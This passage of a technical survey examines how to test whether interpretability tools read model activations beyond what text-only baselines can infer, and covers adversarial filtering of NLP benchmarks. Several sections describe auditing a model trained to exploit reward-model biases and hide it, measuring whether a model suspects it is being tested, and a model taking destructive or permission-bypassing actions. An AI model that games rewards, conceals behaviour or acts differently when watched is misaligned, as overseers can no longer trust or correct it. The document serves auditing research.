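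The gain from interpretability tools also depends on how the target model was trained. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess their behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger version of this training. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker version, five tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger version, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 points.

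### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a much larger uplift. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ(j) = average of [h(j, fine-tuned) − h(j, original)]

They used Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn these differences into words. They also used the differences to steer the fine-tuned model, which made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the output was full of recipes. An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to identify what the model had been fine-tuned for. It could also send five prompts to both models.

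The baseline was fairly strong because it was the same agent, could send up to 50 prompts to both models, and saw their ordinary replies to the 20 prompts used for steering. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent with activation differences identified at least the broad topic or aim in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the baseline. The agent with activation differences succeeded in 82% of cases even without sending any prompts.

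Web text contains no information about the fine-tuning, so no reader of the inputs could have found the answer in them. A better questioner might still have found it. In *AuditBench*, more than 80% of runs using the text-continuation tool with the auxiliary model found the hidden behaviour in models trained on synthetic documents. Those models and tasks were different, but most of the 33 models here also learned from synthetic documents, so this tool would be a natural baseline to add.

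The signal also depends on a training method that few developers would use for a real product. Ordinary chat training left few or no traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, no agent scored higher on average than the grade for naming the broad topic. They recommend mixing in unrelated data when building test models, because models trained without it are unrealistically easy to interpret.

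### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents a harder target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned that its habits were documented reward-model biases.

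Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post on the same work, reports that agents with the autoencoder but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents that could talk to the target but lacked the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to reward models, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

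This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but weaker evidence that it reads the target's activations. The researchers started the autoencoder from a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study. The autoencoder could have recovered only "chocolate" and "recipe" from an activation and supplied the connection to reward models itself. Millicent Li and colleagues' verbalizers seem to have done something similar when they named the attributes of invented people whom the target had never learned about.

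One control would be to give the autoencoder an ordinary Haiku 3.5's activations on the same conversation. If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, those mentions would come from the autoencoder itself rather than the activations. A second control would be to train a copy of the misaligned model to write the same kind of description from the text. If an agent given these descriptions also won 12% to 15% of the time, the benefit would have come from training the model to describe information it already had.

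The grading rules may also have favoured the agent with the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier rubric gave too little credit to reports that used evidence from model internals, so they extended it to accept that evidence. An agent with only a chat interface can't supply such evidence, though it could still win by naming the study.

The best baseline that didn't use activations became much stronger when agents could search the pretraining documents. Many searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately. The autoencoder gave no benefit when agents had this access.

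### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural-language autoencoders to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check the 50 resulting descriptions for signs of such a suspicion. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description showed these signs. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations. The model never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive-coding runs.

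These figures have no ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes. They also depend heavily on the rule for combining descriptions. If each of 50 descriptions had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware from false alarms alone. The low rate on real conversations rules out that many false alarms in ordinary text, but they could be more common in text that looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as calibrated and recommend using them only for comparisons.

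To support the measure, they checked whether it moved in the expected direction. It was higher on most evaluations than in real use, and equal or lower after Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. But a person reading the prompts would expect the same changes, and another Claude model that compared the two versions often judged the rewritten one more realistic. So these comparisons don't show whether the measure reflects the model's belief or just the text of the prompt. For example, the grader counted a description as aware if it said "Consistent with swebench task format", which anyone familiar with the benchmark could have written from the prompt.

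Steering is more informative because it changes the activations directly. When the researchers added a vector associated with being tested, the measure rose on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The descriptions must therefore depend on something other than the original prompt. But the autoencoder may have just described the added vector, and steering can also change the reply that the tokens come from. A cleaner experiment would keep the reply's text fixed and change only the activations.

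A transcript-only baseline would be easy to add. Another copy of Opus 4.6 would read the text up to each of the 50 tokens and write a description in the same style, and the same grader would mark it. If this gave a rate of about 26% on SWE-bench, the overall rate would not be evidence of anything beyond the text.

The reference can't reveal what the target believed either, since a reader may become suspicious where the target did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this problem for the related method of asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, because the model might then combine clues that it hadn't combined while writing. The most useful cases are therefore transcripts on which the autoencoder and the reader disagree. If the autoencoder's result predicted which of these transcripts would change when the prompt became more realistic, it would provide information that the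 reader had missed.

### Transcript references in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, states on the basis of interpretability analyses that the model is aware, while taking some destructive actions, that they are transgressive. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most such case studies don't include a baseline that reads only the transcript, so we generally can't tell how much the interpretability tools added. For the Mythos 5 claim, the baseline would be a model that reads the same transcripts and judges whether the actions look transgressive. That model could well reach the same conclusion from the user's instructions and the commands Mythos 5 ran.

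Karvonen and colleagues note that claims about a model's beliefs often imply claims about cause. For example, saying that a model thought it was legitimate to bypass its permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have done so had it thought otherwise. The CHIVE tools did not improve performance on causal questions of this kind, so the researchers treat tool outputs as only suggestive evidence for causal claims and recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

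Researchers often defend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked this defence against four case studies from the autoencoder paper. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In all four cases, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

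The people who wrote those descriptions already knew the causes, so their wording may have hinted at them. Four published cases are also too few to show that a text reader can usually do as well. A fairer test would use descriptions written before anyone knew the cause and count how many hypotheses the researchers had to check with each method before reaching the right one.

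## Removing the items a text reader can solve

When a text reader can answer many of a benchmark's items, an obvious remedy is to delete those items. Researchers in natural language processing call this adversarial filtering and have used it to build several well-known datasets. It reliably makes a benchmark harder for the model that does the filtering, but whether the remaining items test the intended ability depends on why that model got them wrong.

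### Replacing wrong answers that look wrong

SWAG is a commonsense test with 113,000 items. Each item gives a video caption and four possible endings for the next one, and the right ending is what the real caption said. People who write wrong answers leave habits behind, as in SNLI, so Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had a language model write 1,023 candidate endings for each caption. They chose among the candidates with a loop:

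1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training items to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test item, find wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one, and replace two of them with candidates that it scores higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that used mostly stylistic features, such as length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any generated ending they preferred to the real one. The best model tested scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%.

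BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 74.8% without the captions, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. They reran the filtering loop with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, probably because all the candidates differed from human writing in similar ways. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%, so the quality of the candidates limits how well such a filter works.

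HellaSwag therefore generated endings with GPT and used a large version of BERT as the classifier. This BERT model scored 47.3% on the finished dataset, while people scored 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that, unless methods improved, reaching human accuracy would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card.

### Deleting predictable items with AFLite

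AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes whole items and needs no generated answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a dataset of sentences with a blank and two options to fill it. They started with 53,000 items from crowd workers and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 items, set those items aside, and use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a fixed vector.
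2. Draw 10,000 of these items at random, train a logistic regression to predict the right option from the vector, and apply it to all the items outside the draw.
3. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than 500 items reach 0.75.

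In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers predict the answer to any given item. If 45 of them are right, the item scores 45/50 = 0.9 and is a candidate for deletion. Because those classifiers never trained on the item, a high score means a simple rule learned from other items also works on this one. In one item that AFLite flagged, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones "because he was very weak". The negative word applies to the person described less favorably, a pattern that recurs across the dataset.

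The procedure left 12,282 items. People scored 94.0% on the test items, so the items were still answerable. RoBERTa scored 79.1%, but only when its training data included the deleted items. A RoBERTa that saw only the words near the blank scored 50.0%, which is chance. Models of the time could learn very little from the remaining items alone. RoBERTa performed at chance after training on only the 9,248 remaining training items, but scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 items from the larger set.

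*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets. It cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 items to 92,000 and filtered the evaluation items too. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a random subset of the same size for comparison.

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
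| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The hypothesis-only model lost more than 20 points but stayed well above the 33% expected from guessing. The repeated rounds also made a difference. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

### Later models regained the lost points

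All three filtered datasets became much easier within a few years.

| Dataset | Best model at release | People | A later model | Later model without the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59.2 | 88 | 86.7 (BERT) | 74.8 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 95.6 | 92 (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 70 |
| WinoGrande | 79.1 | 94.0 | 87.5 (GPT-4) | not reported |

The HellaSwag figures for Qwen follow from results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), which removed the context from each item or replaced it with filler text and found that about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash also annotated the validation set for the paper and flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of the items. Newer models can reliably detect these flaws, which BERT couldn't in 2019. Filtering therefore removes only the shortcuts that the filter can detect, so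 a filtered benchmark needs retesting whenever better text readers appear.

The evidence on WinoGrande is less direct. In *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues paraphrased the validation items so that the blank came last, and every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. The paraphrases also changed which words the researchers scored, so not all of the drop is evidence that models relied on the original wording. According to *Back to Square One* (2021), it is unclear how free of artifacts an AFLite dataset is.

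### Filters remove ability along with shortcuts

AFLite can't distinguish items that are easy for a model because of an artifact from items that are easy because the model has the ability in question. Its vectors come from a model already fine-tuned on the task, so a linear classifier may recover an answer that the model worked out without using an artifact. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that they may have deleted genuinely easy items, which would help explain why people's accuracy fell by ten points.

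Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. If the filter model has mastered a skill, filtering removes the items that require it, and the benchmark no longer covers that skill. A new model can also top the leaderboard without making fewer mistakes than the filter model, as long as its mistakes are different, because the items that would expose them are gone.

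In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of filter matters. They filtered the validation sets of four datasets with each of 18 models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but after the strongest filter none scored above 45%. The models' ranking changed from one filter to the next. When the filter and the evaluated model came from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model never rose in the ranking and usually fell several places.

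This is a particular problem for verbalizers, because the verbalizer and the text reader are often both copies of the target model. Filtering with that reader would probably penalize this verbalizer more than one built on another model family. The same verbalizer could rank first or last depending on the reader used for filtering.

Filtering can also make an oracle appear better than a text reader when it has no real advantage. Suppose both answer using only the text, each has a 60% chance of being right on every item, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 items, the reader misses about 40, and the oracle gets about 24 of those right. The oracle therefore scores 60% on the filtered set and the reader scores zero, but the reader would also get about 24 right if it answered those 40 items again. To avoid this, a designer should filter on many attempts per item, as AFLite does with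 its 64 classifiers, and compare the oracle with new answers to the remaining items, preferably from a different reader.

Deleting items one by one can undo other safeguards. WinoGrande's writers produced twin sentences that differ in a word or two and have opposite answers, like the paired pictures in visual question answering. AFLite often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining items lack a twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. If a benchmark uses pairs to control for a cue, the filter should keep or delete both items in a pair.

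### Label errors survive the filter

A good reader disagrees with most wrong labels, so a filter tends to keep the mislabelled items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels. The reader misses 10% of the 950 clean items, which is 95, and disagrees with 90% of the 50 wrong labels, which is 45. The filter keeps these 140 items, and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 45/140, or 32%. In general, if e is the original share of errors, m the reader's miss rate on clean items and d the rate at which it disagrees with wrong labels, the new share is

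e′ = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·m)

A method that always gives the true answer would score 95% on the original benchmark and at most 68% on the filtered one. A more accurate reader leaves a higher proportion of wrong labels. If it misses only 2% of the clean items, 19 of them remain alongside the 45 wrong labels, and e′ is 70%.

Phang and colleagues filtered the validation sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, in which five people had labelled each item. The stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed on the items that remained. The researchers couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Gevers and colleagues found that 82 of the 1,267 items in WinoGrande's validation set broke the rules of the task or had grammatical errors, even though crowd workers had checked every item before filtering.

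Le Bras and colleagues report one result in the other direction. They built an artificial dataset with a planted cue and deliberately flipped some labels, and AFLite deleted most of the flipped items, probably because the cue predicted the flipped labels too. A filter that learns from the labels can remove systematic errors because they are predictable, but it keeps random ones. The answers of a prompted language model that never trained on the labels would differ from both kinds of wrong label, so a filter based on it would keep both.

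Benchmarks for verbalizers are likely to have many label errors, because language models often write the reference answers and judge the replies. The risk is greatest when a language model derived the reference answer from the prompt, as in LatentQA. The prompt then contains everything needed to work out the label, so if a strong text reader misses an item, either the answer is hard to infer from the prompt or the label is wrong.

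### Filtering an oracle's answers about backtracking

Jakkli and colleagues applied a text filter to the answers of an activation oracle. They had Qwen3-32B solve arithmetic problems in 2,000 runs and used a language model to find points where Qwen changed course. Before running the oracle, they also filtered these cases, keeping those in which the preceding text didn't make the reason for the change obvious. The oracle received activations from a few tokens, such as the end of a number and the word "Wait", and had to explain the change.

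A judge model rated about 10% of the answers correct and specific. Removing the cases that a text reader could answer cut that share to about 5%, leaving roughly 100 out of 2,300.

The 5% is a share of all cases, including those the text reader could answer. The oracle's accuracy on the filtered set would be higher, but Jakkli and colleagues don't report the total number of cases the reader solved, which is needed to calculate it. For example, if the reader could answer 30% of all cases, the oracle would have been right on about 7% of the rest.

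Even 7% would be hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly accepted 3% of the oracle's 2,300 answers, about 70 successes would be false. The filter would remove few of them because the reader has no reason to give the same wrong explanation, so most of the remaining 100 could be judging errors. Some could be cases the reader missed by chance and would get right on a second attempt. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a follow-up experiment suggests that the oracle's correct answers mostly restate keywords near the tokens it was given.

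The filter was still worth applying because it took only a few thousand language model calls. It gives an upper limit on how often the oracle found something this reader could not, but it doesn't show that the oracle read any of the remaining answers from the activations.

### Writing questions that the text does not answer

Bauer and colleagues wanted better training data for oracles than LatentQA, and they tried to avoid text inversion when generating the questions so that they would have less to delete afterwards. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of thought from the target model and had it split the text into two parts and write a question about the second. They instructed it to write questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there.

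Replacing LatentQA with these questions, and changing nothing else, raised the oracle's score on their test suite AObench from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is 0. This was the largest gain from any single change they made, and the answers also became more specific. The questions are therefore useful for training, but the gain isn't evidence that answering them requires activations.

The procedure resembles SWAG's, but without the classifier. Sonnet had to predict what would be hard for a text reader, without access to the activations that were supposed to contain the answer. Bauer and colleagues advise others to check explicitly whether a black-box monitor can solve an evaluation, but they report no such check for these questions. It would be easy to add one by giving a strong reader the first part of the text and the question several times, then rewriting any question the reader usually answers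 correctly.

It is harder to establish whether the activations contain the answer. The second part of a chain of thought depends partly on random sampling, and activations from the first part can't reflect random choices the model hasn't made yet. If the model might try either factoring or substitution next, a question about which one it tried is as hard for a perfect oracle as it is for a text reader. A filter that removes the questions a text reader can solve would keep questions like this.

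A designer could remove many of them by sampling, say, twenty continuations from the target model at the split and keeping a question only if most give the same answer. Ivanova and colleagues derived most of the labels for their chain-of-thought tasks from repeated samples for a similar reason. But an auditor who can run the target could get the answer the same way, so the remaining questions could show that an oracle reads activations but not that the oracle is needed.

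### Telling a hard test from an impossible one

People could still answer the filtered items in SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. On HellaSwag they scored 95.6%, so a model's score of 47% on the same items could not be blamed on unanswerable questions. Nobody can look at a vector of several thousand numbers and say what the right answer is, so a filtered benchmark for activation-reading methods lacks this check. If every method scores near zero, the methods may be poor or the activations may not contain the answers.

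Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy detection task illustrates the difficulty. The written reasoning never mentioned the user's preference, so text inversion could not help, and the oracle reached an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe the researchers trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, where it could have memorized the answers. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that the activations contain information the oracle missed. A probe tested on new items would have been a good substitute for the human score.

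Planted facts provide a weaker check, because a fact the target has learned may still be missing from the activations that the verbalizer receives, as may have happened with PersonaQA-Fantasy. A probe that recovers the fact from those activations is stronger evidence that they contain it.

Without such a check, filtering leaves an unknown mix of items that need activations, hard reading problems, mislabelled items and unanswerable questions. If the labels follow from the prompt, there may be no items that need activations, since another text reader could in principle solve every correctly labelled item. Filtering makes more sense when the label comes from the target's weights or measured behaviour, because the text reader's successes are then mostly lucky guesses or common knowledge, and the remaining items could test access to the model. Even then, it is better to mark the solved items than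 to discard them. An oracle that fails on the marked items can't recover even what is in the prompt, which a designer would want to know before interpreting its failures on the others.

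## Finding the cue and changing it

When a text baseline scores well, the designer learns that something in the text predicts the answer, but not what it is. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of 69 papers on weaknesses in inference datasets and models, makes this point about partial-input baselines. To find the cue, researchers count how often each feature appears with each label. They then change the cue, or write items in which it points to the wrong answer, and check how the answers change.

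### Counting words against labels

Gururangan and colleagues looked for give-away words in SNLI with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [p(w, y) / (p(w) · p(y))] = log₂ [p(y | w) / p(y)]

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives counts for 133,629 SNLI training pairs, about a third for each label. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, so its PMI with that label is log₂(0.84/0.333), or 1.33 bits. "Consuming" occurs ten times, eight in entailments, so its PMI with entailment is 1.26 bits.

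PMI gives the two words almost the same score, although eight out of ten for "consuming" could easily be luck in a vocabulary of thousands. Gururangan and colleagues handled this by adding 100 to every count. With the figures above, this would lower "consuming" to 0.06 bits and "sleeping" only to 1.20. The choice of 100 is arbitrary.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced it with a significance test. If a word occurs n times, a share p̂ of them with some label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

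z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

"Sleeping" has a z-score of 45 and "consuming" has one of 3.1. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues tested 28,000 words at a significance level of 1%, divided by the number of words to correct for multiple tests. This puts the threshold at about z = 5, so of the two words only "sleeping" counts as an artifact.

The test also flags common words with a slight skew. A word that occurs 10,000 times exceeds the threshold if 36% of its uses share a label, compared with 33% by chance. "For" and "to" score highest for the neutral label, although PMI would rank them far down the list. Such words seem to influence models. When a model trained on SNLI was given only one word as input, the 50 highest-scoring words for a label made that label 8 to 15 percentage points more probable than the 50 lowest-scoring words did.

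The test assumes that no single feature should predict the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. In film reviews, "amazing" usually accompanies a positive verdict, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negative one. For activation-reading methods, the assumption suits labels that the text isn't meant to determine, such as which secret a model is hiding, but not the currency task, where "Canada" should predict "dollar".

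Interpretability benchmarks are often too small for this test. With two equally common labels and a threshold of 5, a word that always appears with the same label has to occur 25 times before the test flags it. A benchmark of 20 prompts could therefore contain a word that perfectly predicts the label and still pass. Word counts also miss cues that aren't words, such as the bad grammar that Poliak and colleagues found in FN+.

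### Cues that come from the writer

If one person wrote many of the items, a model may learn that person's habits, and a random split puts those habits in both the training and test data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) avoids this by testing models on items from annotators who wrote none of the training items.

Recruiting more annotators helps only with habits they don't share. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues model a shared habit as a rule for rejecting items. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and writers discard a fraction r of the items in which a word appears with the "wrong" one. The word then appears with its favoured label in a share of

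p = 1/(2 − r)

of the remaining cases. If writers discard half of these items, p is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't lower it, and only makes the skew easier to detect.

Language models write many recent benchmarks, so the equivalent split is by model and prompt template. Proebsting and Poliak gave language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. GPT-4 used "swimming" in 16,281 hypotheses, 92% of which were contradictions. Those contradictions made up about a third of all the contradictions it wrote. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the generated datasets and 72% on the human-written one.

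Holding out one writer's examples may not be enough, because people and language models have similar writing habits. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on new human-written ones.

### Items on which the cue misleads

A designer who suspects a cue can write items for which that cue predicts the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it.

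HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test set built from 30 templates, with 1,000 items each. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule, half the items support it and half contradict it. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer," but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors."

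Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on items where the cue gave the correct label. Where it gave the wrong label, they mostly scored below 10%, against 50% for chance, and BERT scored 0% on items whose two sentences swapped subject and object. Averaging the two groups would make these results look like guessing, so each group needs its own score. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because crowd workers scored 75% on the first group (entailments) and 77% on the second (non-entailments).

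Adding 30,000 items of the same kinds to the training data largely fixed the problem, but partly by teaching BERT new rules. When McCoy and colleagues left entailed passive sentences out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on them. It had probably learned from the remaining passives that passive sentences are never entailments.

PersonaQA-Shuffled is a test of this kind for verbalizers, since a person's name usually suggests the wrong country.

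### Contrast sets and balancing

Experts can build a contrast set without first guessing what the cue is. They make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer but keep most of the wording. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one item, an officer followed a normal progression "once she was picked" as an astronaut. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. Most edits took one to three minutes.

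On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, a leading model's F1 score fell from 79.9 on the original items to 54.2 on the edited ones. People lost 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where the researchers tested them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency on DROP was 39.0%.

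Consistency is bound to be lower than accuracy, so it helps to compare it with the value expected if mistakes were independent. One parser had to decide which word a phrase such as "with great urgency" belongs to. It was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its mistakes were independent, consistency would be about 0.647 × 0.460, or 30%, but it was 17.3%. The parser often gave the same answer after an edit that changed the correct one, as a model that relies on the unchanged words would. High consistency is weaker evidence against such reliance, because the editors can't try every possible change.

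Edits can also introduce new artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues recommend that about half of the edits change the label. In a set of film reviews where every edit changed the label, the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals, presumably because each unchanged word now tended to appear with the opposite label. In a set of yes-or-no questions where edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, nearly all the skew disappeared.

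Balancing is simpler for a cue that the designer can measure, such as length. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A designer can group the items by length and keep equal numbers of each label in each group, as Ivanova and colleagues did for chains of thought. Gururangan and colleagues prefer balancing to deletion, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" evidence against contradiction.

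Balancing by source works only if every source includes items with every label. In the imagined deception benchmark, the honest and deceptive conversations come from different sources, so choosing a subset of items cannot separate deception from source. The designer also has to collect honest conversations from the model instructed to lie.

### Moving the cue but not the error

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, edited a cue to test whether judges depend on it. A judge is a language model that reads the log of a failed agent run and names the step that caused the failure. In 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, the benchmark's makers caused each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resuming the run. The resumed steps contain no written reasoning, so always naming the last step with reasoning is right in 310 of 311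 runs.

Xu and Gao left the errors in place and had another language model fill the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task. The table shows accuracy in percent before this edit and the change in percentage points after it.

| Judge | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | −9.0 |
| Word-count classifier that reads each step separately | 100 | −9.0 |
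| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the labels, two runs | 99.7–100 | −30.9 and −35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the labels, two runs | 99.7–100 | −97.7 and −99.0 |

The fine-tuned judges had scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, but much of their accuracy depended on where the reasoning stopped. The classifier serves as a control because it has no information about where the reasoning stops. Its nine-point loss therefore measures only the effect of the added text.

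The edit made the final step the last one with reasoning, but at most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to that step. Most of their new mistakes fell between the error and the end of the run. Xu and Gao also report the drop in accuracy, because counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it.

The classifier's perfect score suggests a second cue in the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao couldn't tell whether that wording contains traces of the added instruction or makes the mistake clear enough for a careful reader to notice.

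They also count gains and losses separately. If G is the share of items that only the judge gets right, and L the share that only the baseline gets right, then

accuracy(judge) − accuracy(baseline) = G − L

On 163 failures from AFTraj, another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-count classifier given only the current turn were each right 82 times. Both were right on only 36 of the failures, so each was right on 46 that the other got wrong.

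Most of the disagreement in AFTraj corresponded to whether the failures arose naturally or the benchmark's makers injected them. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations.

| Method | All 163 failures | 108 injected | 55 natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 62.0 | 77.8 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 63.9 | 54.5 |
| Word counts, current turn only | 50.3 | 65.7 | 20.0 |
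| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 48.1 | 54.5 |

The probe has the best overall score, but only because two thirds of the failures are injected. If that share were below 63%, DeepSeek, which reads the text, would rank first. The probe scores 47 points higher on injected failures than on natural ones, but this gap may partly reflect task type, since every coding failure in the set is injected. Among the 68 failures on agentic tasks, the gap is 8.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures should report a separate score for each.

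### The same tokens in different contexts

A researcher can keep the tokens fixed and vary their activations. The method receives activations from the same words in two runs of the target model with different earlier context. If it responds only to those words, it must give the same answer both times.

Jakkli and colleagues used this design to test whether an activation oracle can detect that a problem lacks necessary information. They wrote 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gave only its floor area. They took 54 segments from Qwen3-32B's solutions, such as "No, because it's a", that appear naturally with both versions and don't indicate whether anything is missing. The oracle then classified each segment from its activations, once for the complete problem and once for the incomplete one.

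It gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information for 59% of the segments from complete problems. Since its answers hardly changed, a test with only incomplete problems would have suggested that it detected the missing information more than half the time.

We can't tell from this result whether the information was in the activations, because Qwen may not have detected the gap. A probe trained on some of the problem pairs and tested on others would have helped settle this.

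In a second experiment, Jakkli and colleagues took cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen was about to backtrack, and put a different mistake into Qwen's earlier reasoning. They left the tokens that supplied the activations unchanged. In one case, Qwen had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation at the tokens ". Wait," correctly changed from identities to digits. But "units digit" appeared just before those tokens, so the oracle could have recovered the phrase from the activations.

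For every correct change in the 15 edited runs, the oracle again restated a keyword from just before the tokens it received. The sample is small, partly because many edits stopped Qwen from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason.

AObench includes a general version of this test, called Activation Sensitivity. The oracle receives activations from identical tokens that follow different contexts, and the test scores whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues consider this a relatively clean test and report a significant improvement from their new training methods. However, answers can differ without being correct, and they also vary when the oracle samples twice from the same activations. Answers should therefore differ more between contexts than between repeated samples from one context.

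Bauer and colleagues also tried using a similar criterion as a training reward, alongside others such as specificity. Scores rose on some evaluations and fell on others.

### Earlier text can still leak through

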